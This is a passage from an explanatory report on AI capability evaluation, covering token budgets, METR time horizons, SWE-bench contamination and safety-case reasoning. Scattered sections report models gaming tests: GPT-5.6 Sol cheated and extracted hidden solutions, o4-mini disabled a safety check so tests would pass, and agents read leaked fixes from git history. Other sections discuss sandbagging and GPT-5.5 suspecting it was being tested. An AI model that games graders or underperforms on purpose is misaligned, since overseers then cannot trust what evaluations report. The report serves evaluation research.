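A larger budget can also let a single attempt run longer. AISI raised the limit in its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit, according to OpenAI's playbook. If that is a relative gain, a system that completed 10 steps of an attack under the lower limit would complete about 16 under the higher one. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points:

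score ≈ a + b log₂(budget)

If each doubling adds 4 points, going from 40% to 60% takes five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens. The rule must stop holding before the score reaches 100%. AISI also cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

Outside hacking, the gains from larger budgets depend on the benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues compared evaluators' usual budgets with much larger ones and averaged the gains over six models.

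| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on FrontierMath and HLE varied widely between models. The small gains on the two software benchmarks also need careful interpretation, because the researchers measured them from a starting budget at the top of the usual range. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Only some evaluators use budgets large enough to capture most of that improvement.

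On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

Newer models tend to gain more from a large budget. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models in the study levelled off early, while later models mostly kept improving. A small budget therefore lowers a newer model's score more, and this error does not cancel when an evaluator compares two generations. Exposure to old benchmarks usually favours the newer model, so the two errors can bias a comparison in opposite directions.

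### When a score is only a lower bound

To judge whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the token limit with the score at half the limit:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The growth rate g is the number of points a score gains when the budget increases tenfold. A g below one counts as weak growth. If a score rises from 60.0% to 60.6% over the last doubling, g is 0.6/0.301, or about 2, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2, so the curve is still rising. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and so were all ten models on AISI's short hacking challenges at 50 million.

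If a system's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, that score is a lower bound on what the system could do with a larger budget, provided that the system had no access to leaked answers. OpenAI's playbook says evaluators should present such a score as performance under the tested harness and budget, not as a ceiling. A developer who concludes from such a score that "the system cannot do X" is predicting that the score will soon stop rising as the budget grows.

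A flat curve is better support for that claim, but it can still mislead. A turn limit, a time-out or a harness that loses track of earlier work can stop a model that could have gone further. The choice of score can also hide progress. The Last Ones is a simulated attack with 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who counted only completed attacks and stopped at 20 million would have seen a score of zero at every budget. Counting completed steps would have given some warning that a larger budget might change the result.

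A test budget can also be too large for the claim. A score obtained with 100 million tokens overstates what a user with 1 million will get. McFadyen and colleagues recommend measuring performance at both the high and low ends of the budget curve, because this indicates what a well-funded group could do as well as what almost anyone could.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved mathematics gives every model the same published budget and illustrates how much the results depend on it. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that nobody had settled as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so recognising a success is not a problem.

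Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 budget and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two, a score of 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various harnesses. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
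|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | None |

Every solution to the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have stopped those attempts early. The larger budgets clearly mattered, but the harnesses also varied, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

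Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%, but the successes were very unevenly spread. It solved two conjectures on every attempt and failed every attempt at almost all the others. If its chance of success had been 7% on every attempt at every conjecture, it would probably have solved about 13 conjectures at least once.

Astra's 172 failures on the other conjectures imply that its average chance of solving them is below about 2% per attempt, at 95% confidence. The limit for any single conjecture is much less certain, because Epoch AI tried most of them between two and five times, and even five failures are consistent with a success probability of up to 45%.

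Epoch AI kept Astra's official score at 3%. If an evaluator retries the failures and adds any new successes, the resulting score no longer reflects a stated budget and is unfair to models that had only one attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) designed *FrontierMath Erdős* partly because announcements of AI breakthroughs in mathematics tend to omit failed attempts and cost, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

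The score is also a poor guide to what AI can do without a spending limit. By 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which credits many of the solutions to an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Those results came from outside the benchmark's protocol, so they do not change Astra's score, but they show that 3% is not the limit for AI in general.

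Writing proofs in Lean also uses part of the budget. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long, while a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long. A model may therefore find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before finishing the formal proof.

### What a success costs

If each attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p, a user needs 1/p attempts on average, and the expected cost of a success is a/p. A system that succeeds 5% of the time at $300 per attempt costs $6,000 per success. A company that badly wants the result would pay that, even though a 5% score looks like failure. OpenAI's playbook recommends reporting the expected cost per success because a low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can afford repeated attempts.

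The cost per solution has to include failed attempts. Astra's successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but the benchmark run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each conjecture solved. If that total includes the benchmark run, the three additional conjectures cost about $67,000 each.

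These averages describe the whole set. Conjecture 74 alone would have cost at most $271, and for most of the others nobody knows whether any sum would have been enough. Averages in dollars also go out of date because, as AISI points out, the cost per token tends to fall. Capabilities too expensive to use today may therefore become affordable without any change in the model.

### Success against task length

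A different problem arises when a claim covers longer tasks than the test did. The usual approach is to use METR's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on programming and research tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model is expected to complete with 50% probability. The model itself may take much less time.

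METR estimates the horizon by fitting a logistic curve to the model's results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. This is the item response model from educational testing, with the logarithm of human time used as the measure of difficulty.

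In December 2025, METR published a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. These two figures determine the curve. At 27 minutes P is 0.8, so (27/289)^b must equal 0.25, which makes b about 0.585. For a task of 16 hours, or 960 minutes, (960/289)^0.585 is about 2.02, and

P(960) = 1 / (1 + 2.02) ≈ 33%

The same curve gives 22% for a task that takes a human a 40-hour week.

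### Why the 16-hour prediction is fragile

The prediction uses a point estimate of the horizon, but METR's 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. With the same value of b, the predicted chance of success on a 16-hour task is 22% if the horizon is at the lower end of that interval and 54% if it is at the upper end.

Oddly, the predicted success rate on 16-hour tasks also falls as the 80% horizon rises. If Opus 4.5 had been more reliable on short tasks, with an 80% horizon of 60 minutes instead of 27 and the same 50% horizon, the curve would have been steeper and the prediction would have fallen from 33% to 26%. Conversely, a few broken short tasks that no model could pass would flatten the curve and raise the predicted success rate on long tasks. Both effects come from assuming a logistic curve, and only tests on long tasks can show whether that assumption is right.

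According to METR (2026), only 14 of the 170 tasks in the suite it used in December 2025 would take a human eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of that length, but human testers had completed only five of the 31, and METR estimated the times for the rest. With the enlarged suite, METR's estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon became 320 minutes, with a narrower interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

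The estimates for other models changed more, although the models themselves were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

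In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. According to METR's note on its modelling assumptions, the correction lowered time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Such penalties usually flatten a curve, and when a model solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. That would explain why the correction affected recent models.

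### Where the tasks run out

METR can estimate a model's time horizon well only if the model fails some tasks, and the best models now fail very few. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end is fairly secure because the model solved many tasks that take a few hours. The upper end is uncertain because the model also solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

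Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Running a model on them hundreds of times would still give METR a sample of only five tasks. A model that can do three of the five could plausibly do anywhere from 15% to 95% of all tasks of that length. METR therefore reports Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as at least 16 hours and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

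The 80% horizon is more reliable for these models because it still falls within the range of task lengths tested. For Mythos Preview it was about 4 hours, according to the METR chart reproduced in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

### Longer tasks need larger budgets

Longer tasks also tend to need larger token budgets. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking challenges, AISI compared the time a human needs with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve the task. Token use grew roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task twice as long took about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb rises faster, with thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The comparison leaves out tasks that no agent solved, which may need far more tokens.

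A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, so the fitted curve falls too early and the estimated horizon is too short. For the leading models on AISI's hacking challenges, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Before publishing an estimate, METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, which reduces this error in its figures.

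### How cheating moves the estimate

Near the upper end of the tested task lengths, a few successes can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon, so it matters whether they were genuine. GPT-5.4's results at first implied a horizon of about 13 hours. According to OpenAI's playbook, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR reviewers found that the model had gained some of its successes by exploiting the scoring.

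GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested, exploiting faults in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon is either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the runs in which it cheated. The low figure must come from counting those runs as failures and the high one from counting them as successes. Leaving them out would normally give a figure in between.

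As with looked-up answers, counting these runs as failures may understate the model's ability, and it would be better to fix the faults and rerun the tasks. Leaving the runs out assumes the model would have done about as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others. That would overstate its ability if it cheated because it was stuck.

The 270-hour figure also shows how weakly the data constrain the fitted curve. When a model gets credit for nearly every long task, the curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite. The figure is about 17 times the length at which METR stops trusting its estimates. METR did not consider any of the values reliable, but it still drew a rough conclusion from other evidence that Sol was not far above the best existing models.

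### METR's longer tasks

METR released a new task suite on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, the suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Time horizons continued to grow exponentially.

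Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a time horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and come without uncertainty intervals. If they are right, and if the new suite has enough week-long tasks, a claim about software tasks of that length no longer needs the extrapolation it needed for Opus 4.5. It still depends on METR's estimates of how long the added tasks would take people.

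The results were worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single curve over task length would not show this difference, since a task can be long because it has many steps or because it is hard to tell what a good answer looks like.

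### Objections to the yardstick

Critics have questioned human time as a measure of difficulty from the beginning. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised METR's care in building its tasks but thought the exercise rested on a flawed premise. A task can take a long time without being difficult. Proofreading 500 pages, for example, takes days, though no page is hard. METR partly avoids this problem by excluding work that can be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task.

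In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people and chose them in a way that biases the results. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does that work every day. If every time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the times would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would also distort the trend, and METR has measured the fewest human times for the longest tasks.

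METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, often with weaker data. METR found that horizons grew exponentially in a similar way but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

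### Results on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents succeed at its own researchers' tasks. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Naam argues that such data contradict the forecasts people have drawn from METR's chart. By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly 9 and 6 hours. Part of the gap may exist because METR's testers were unfamiliar with the tasks, since a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam mostly disputes the extrapolations, which go well beyond the 4 hours METR measured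 for Mythos Preview.

He also argues that real progress is much slower than the forecasts imply, but OpenAI's figures support this only at high reliability. If we fit METR's kind of curve to the two rates for each month, using the middle of each range of lengths, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 130 in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This rough calculation uses only two points and extrapolates down to short tasks, just as the calculation for Opus 4.5 extrapolated up to long ones. But it suggests that agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are getting reliable at short ones. If so, a forecast based on the 50% horizon would mislead anyone who needs dependable results.

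Success rates also varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. For deciding which of these jobs to give the agents, the three rates would be more useful than any estimate of how long a task the agents can complete.

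## SWE-bench Verified: how one benchmark's assumptions failed

For most of 2025, developers reported a new model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from real software projects, to show that the model could program. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had published the set, stopped reporting scores on it. Exposure, lookup, grader gaming and faulty tests had all affected the benchmark, and most of these problems came from how its makers built the items.

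### From a bug report to a test item

Programmers share much of the world's open-source code on GitHub, a website where each project has a repository of its files and their history. A user who finds a bug describes it in a post called an issue. Someone then proposes a change to the code (a pull request), often with new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, turned these records into test items. Its makers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python repositories and kept the 2,294 that passed a set of filters and whose tests gave different results before and after the fix (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025, *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*).

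For each item, the model receives the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The grader runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass after the change. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Some of the original SWE-bench items were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 items, with three engineers assigned to each. The 500 that passed the review became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

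This method produces realistic tasks with little effort, but the fix for each task is public before the task exists. It appears in every later version of the project, in the project's stored history and often in its release notes. Removing the benchmark's own files from the training data doesn't remove any of these. A programmer also wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so another correct fix may not pass.

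### The rise in scores

The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues later ran 24 models on the benchmark at Amazon, five times each, using one harness that they adapted slightly to each model family (*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, 2026). The table gives their results for five Claude models as a historical record, because Anthropic has released newer ones.

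| Model | Date of model | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 96.6% |

Scores hardly changed between the two Opus models of late 2025 and early 2026, then rose by 16 points. When OpenAI wrote its announcement, it could see only the pause, and it asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

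### Fixes the models remembered

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for signs that models had seen the benchmark in training. GPT-5 was given the official fix for each item and prompted three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about that item. It could try different approaches over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much the answers revealed that was not in the prompts, and in the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself.

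All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the task for some items. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only an item's identifier, produced the corrected line of code and its line number. Nobody could guess these details, so the models had trained on the fixes or on something that quoted them. But OpenAI didn't publish how many items were affected, so nobody can estimate the effect on a score.

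*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models recall benchmark items. Reviewers revealed each issue to a model a piece at a time and looked for correct details in its answers that they had not yet revealed. Each model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the items, and on more than 18% it recalled the fix itself or details of the tests. The lower figure is safer evidence of recall, because the higher one includes cases in which the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows the project well could often work out from the bug report.

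To measure how much scores depended on familiarity, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories. They reworded the issues and renamed files and functions throughout, so a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. They also reordered the code within files and rewrote the code around each bug without changing what it did. For the code changes, they ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

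The disguise lowered four models' scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and the renaming had the largest effect. The drop probably didn't happen just because unfamiliar names make any task harder, since the same disguise left scores about the same on newer items, which appeared after the models' release. The models did need more steps on those items.

These losses still don't measure L, the amount a leak adds to a score. Some of the lost advantage may have been general knowledge of popular projects such as Django, which is useful to a programmer working on Django. The comparison also misses any part of the leak that remains because a model recognises a bug despite the new names. The four models were mostly small and inexpensive, so the results may not carry over to the leading models.

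### Fixes the models could look up

Git, the program that tracks a project's history, stores every version of the code. To set up an item, the evaluator returns the repository to its state before the fix, but the stored history may still contain the fix, and an agent can display it with an ordinary command. Users of SWE-bench Verified discovered in 2025 that agents were doing this. The benchmark's maintainers called it a simple bug. Their code for hiding the later history had missed some of it, and they corrected the code. One of them added that only recent models seemed to have used the exposed history.

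This leak had little effect on the runs CAISI examined. CAISI gave five models one attempt at each of 498 of the items. It found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at later changes in the history, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on. The models also had internet access to install software, and on two items o3 used it to read a newer version of the code and then passed.

Grader gaming was slightly more common. On five items, equal to one percentage point of the score, o4-mini passed the tests with a change that would clearly not have solved the problem in real use. In one case the bug made a safety check fail, and o4-mini disabled the check. CAISI found no such successes by the other models, though its review may have missed some. Several models also edited the tests, but this did not affect their scores because the grader restores the original tests before scoring.

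A model can also pass the grader without cheating and still write a change that is of little use to the project. METR (2026) asked maintainers to review passing changes from five models, and reports that the maintainers would not have merged many of them.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

For its audit, OpenAI chose the 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 items:

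- In 49 items the tests demanded a detail that the issue didn't mention. One item from pylint, a program that checks Python code, requires a new function called `get_annotation`. A solution that gives the function any other name fails.
- In 26 items the tests covered extra features. An item from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.
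- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to items that o3 did not solve consistently, so it does not estimate the fault rate in the rest of the benchmark. The other 362 items may also contain faults, but probably fewer, because o3 passed their tests consistently.

Faulty tests favour the models with the most exposure to the benchmark. They lower the score of a model that solves problems without having seen the fixes, but a model that has memorised an official fix can reproduce the names that the tests require. For example, one Django item requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on that item mentioned that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI counts 31 items that GPT-5.2 solved although the auditors considered them almost impossible.

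### An honest ceiling of 84%?

If nobody could legitimately pass the 82 faulty items, a model that solved everything else would score

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

Opus 5 scored 96.6%, although the best score in February 2026, 80.9%, had seemed close to the limit. Its score equals about 483 items passed in an average run. Only 418 items are outside the faulty group, so Opus 5 must have passed at least 65 of the 82 faulty items.

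That doesn't prove that it had memorized 65 fixes, because the calculation assumes that the faulty items can't be solved any other way, which is probably false. OpenAI described them as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable. A model that follows a project's naming habits may well call its function `get_annotation`. A thorough model may find and fix the two other SymPy bugs without being asked. The auditors may also have been too pessimistic about some items.

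A score above 84% therefore shows that the model met some requirements that the auditors thought a solver could hardly know about, but not whether it inferred or remembered them. Opus 5 probably didn't look them up online, because Gupta and colleagues turned off internet access.

A further test would be to sort the 82 items by how easy the missing detail is to guess. If Opus 5 passed the items with guessable details and failed those with arbitrary names, inference would be the better explanation. Arbitrary names work a little like the nonsense questions that some benchmark writers plant as markers, but the evidence would be weaker because nobody knows how often an unexposed model would guess each name.

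Some items also fail for reasons unrelated to the model or the tests. Gupta and colleagues name two from the astronomy library Astropy on which correct solutions fail because of faults in the setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 items that Epoch AI could validate on its own computers.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages. Scale AI drew other tasks from private repositories. To limit exposure, the benchmark uses code with restrictive licences, according to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), a brief news summary. The licences are presumably meant to deter developers from training on the code, but they can't prevent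 it. When OpenAI questioned models about Pro, it found fewer and milder signs of exposure than for Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

SWE-bench Pro soon had problems too. The best score on its public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the earlier recommendation to use Pro.

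An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Software agents then examined these tasks under the supervision of a researcher, who judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the full set. Nobody looked as closely at the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true number could be higher.

The faults OpenAI counted on Verified mostly made the tests too strict, but some tests on Pro are too lenient and accept incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all Pro tasks, while the researcher's review put the figure at 4.1%. Because a broken task can raise or lower a score, the share of broken tasks doesn't set a ceiling on scores. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks passed, and at least 56 of those must be among the 200 the researcher judged broken. Lenient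 tests could explain about 30 of those 56 passes. The rest raise the same question as Opus 5's score on Verified.

OpenAI is not neutral here, because it competes with Anthropic, whose models have the highest scores on Pro in Gupta and colleagues' results. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

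### What the history leak was worth

Pro had the same leak as Verified, and here Gupta and colleagues could measure its effect. They ran each model in the official test environment and then in a copy without any of the changes made after the task's starting point. The table gives percentage scores for seven of the models.

| Model | Later history present | Later history removed | Change in points |
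|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 56.6 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6 | 57.5 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8 | 43.4 | −14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 50.6 | −6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6 | 53.7 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0 | 54.5 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7 | 50.0 | −3.7 |

Changes of about a point are within the noise. The leak made no measurable difference for most of the models tested, but it reversed some comparisons. Opus 4.6 scored 2.9 points above Opus 4.5 with the later history present and 3.1 points below it with that history removed. Qwen3-Coder Next dropped from third place to last among these seven models.

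How much a model gained depended on whether it read the project's history, which programmers often do to understand a bug and some models do without being told. When Gupta and colleagues instructed Qwen3.6 27B to consult the history, its score rose from 51.4% to 66.8%, compared with 49.7% when the later history was removed. A few added instructions in the harness's prompt can thus greatly change how much a leak raises a score.

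The leak also appeared in a third benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. The code that built its test environments removed later history from Python projects but not from projects in other languages, according to *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026). After the leak was cleaned up, none of eight models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, now deletes the whole history before each run and restores it for scoring. This closes the leak completely but also removes older history that a programmer could legitimately consult.

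### Which comparisons remained informative

The most reliable comparisons were between one model's scores on the original and altered versions of the test. Gupta and colleagues removed the later history, and Chen and colleagues renamed the functions. In each case, the model's training was the same in both runs, so the difference in scores came from the change to the test.

Large score differences between model generations also remained meaningful. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, measured with the same harness, the score rose 7.8 points on Verified, 11.1 on Pro and 11.3 on Deep-SWE, a newer benchmark of larger repairs. Memory of old fixes could inflate the first two results, and perhaps the third, but the easier explanation for improvement on all three is that Opus 5 is better at repairing software.

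The headline rise on Pro, from 23.3% to 80.3%, is a less reliable guide to how fast models improved. Claude Sonnet 4 is older than the benchmark but scored 44.3% in Gupta and colleagues' harness, and removing the later history made almost no difference to that score. If 23.3% was the best result when Pro appeared, a model that already existed could have nearly doubled it with a better harness. When both models run in the same harness, the rise from Sonnet 4 to Opus 5 is about 35 points, compared with the headline rise of 57.

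Small differences between leading models' scores on Verified were never safe to interpret. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored exactly 80.8% on Verified, but Gemini was 3.9 points ahead on SWE-bench Pro without the later repository history. Scores from different dates are also harder to compare if the evaluator changed the harness in between, as Epoch AI did in February 2026.

Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". It considers the benchmark mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects, even apart from training exposure and faulty tests. A high score is some evidence that a model can help maintain Django, but a company with private code needs other evidence, because a model can't have seen that code's fixes, names or conventions in training.

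## Reporting assumptions and making decisions that depend on them

A company that misreads a coding score may buy the wrong assistant, and a developer that misreads a test of hacking or biology may release a model that helps someone cause serious harm. Developers defend their releases with safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe. In these, they often claim that a model cannot do something dangerous because it failed when evaluators asked it to. Outsiders can judge this claim only if the developer describes the tools, budget and elicitation used in the test.

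### From a failed test to a claim of safety

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, broke the argument into steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it fails, the developer concludes that it is safe to deploy. Written out, the inference is

failed the proxy tasks → cannot do the proxy tasks → cannot do the dangerous tasks → cannot cause serious harm

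The first arrow assumes adequate elicitation. The second assumes that a model must be able to do the proxy task before it can do the dangerous one. The third assumes that the evaluators thought of every dangerous task that matters. If each assumption has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold may be as low as 85%.

Evaluators usually assume that their proxy tasks are at least as demanding as the real job, which they need in order to show that a model can do the job. To show that a model can't do it, they need to assume instead that nobody could do the job without being able to do the proxy tasks. Suppose the danger is a break-in to a company's network and the proxy is writing an exploit for a software flaw. A model that fails the proxy might still get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

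Poor elicitation can make an evaluation greatly underestimate a model's capabilities. In a follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart cite results for GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On one benchmark, it initially exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. With a better harness, it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

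A model may also fail because it refuses the task or underperforms on purpose. OpenAI's playbook describes a test by the evaluation company Apollo in which GPT-5.5 had reason to think that high scores might block its deployment. It still answered correctly. But in 52% of those runs, and in none of the comparison runs, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test. Its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of what it would do if it did not suspect one.

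How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. For misuse, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than an attacker could. They may have an advantage if they can use a version without safety training or fine-tune the model. That advantage shrinks or disappears if someone steals the model's parameters or the developer publishes them. For a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, evaluators would have to find the limit of what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify claiming to have found it.

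Developers also use tests to predict what future models will do. They look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and treat further training as safe while the precursors are absent. This works only if the dangerous capability requires the precursor and appears long enough after it for a test to take place in between. Suppose a developer tests a model each time its training compute doubles, and the dangerous capability appears at 1.5 times the compute of the precursor. If the precursor appears just after one test, the dangerous capability will appear before the next. Both could also appear at once if the same improvement produces them.

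### How much a failure proves

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show what a model can do but can't set an upper limit on its capabilities, because failing to elicit a capability is not strong evidence that the model lacks it. Their conclusion seems right for careless tests but too strong for thorough ones.

Suppose evaluators start with a 20% chance that a model has a certain dangerous capability. Their test reveals the capability with probability d if the model has it, and never gives a false alarm. If the model fails, the remaining chance that it has the capability is

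0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8]

The remaining risk is 11% if d is 50%, about 5% if d is 80%, and about 1% if d is 95%. A failure in a thorough test is therefore evidence of inability. But d depends on the elicitation and the proxy tasks, and an evaluator who can't justify a value for d can't say whether the remaining risk is 1% or 11%. Nobody has good grounds for any value of d when a model acts on its own and uses strategies that no evaluator has thought of.

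### Publish, justify or stop

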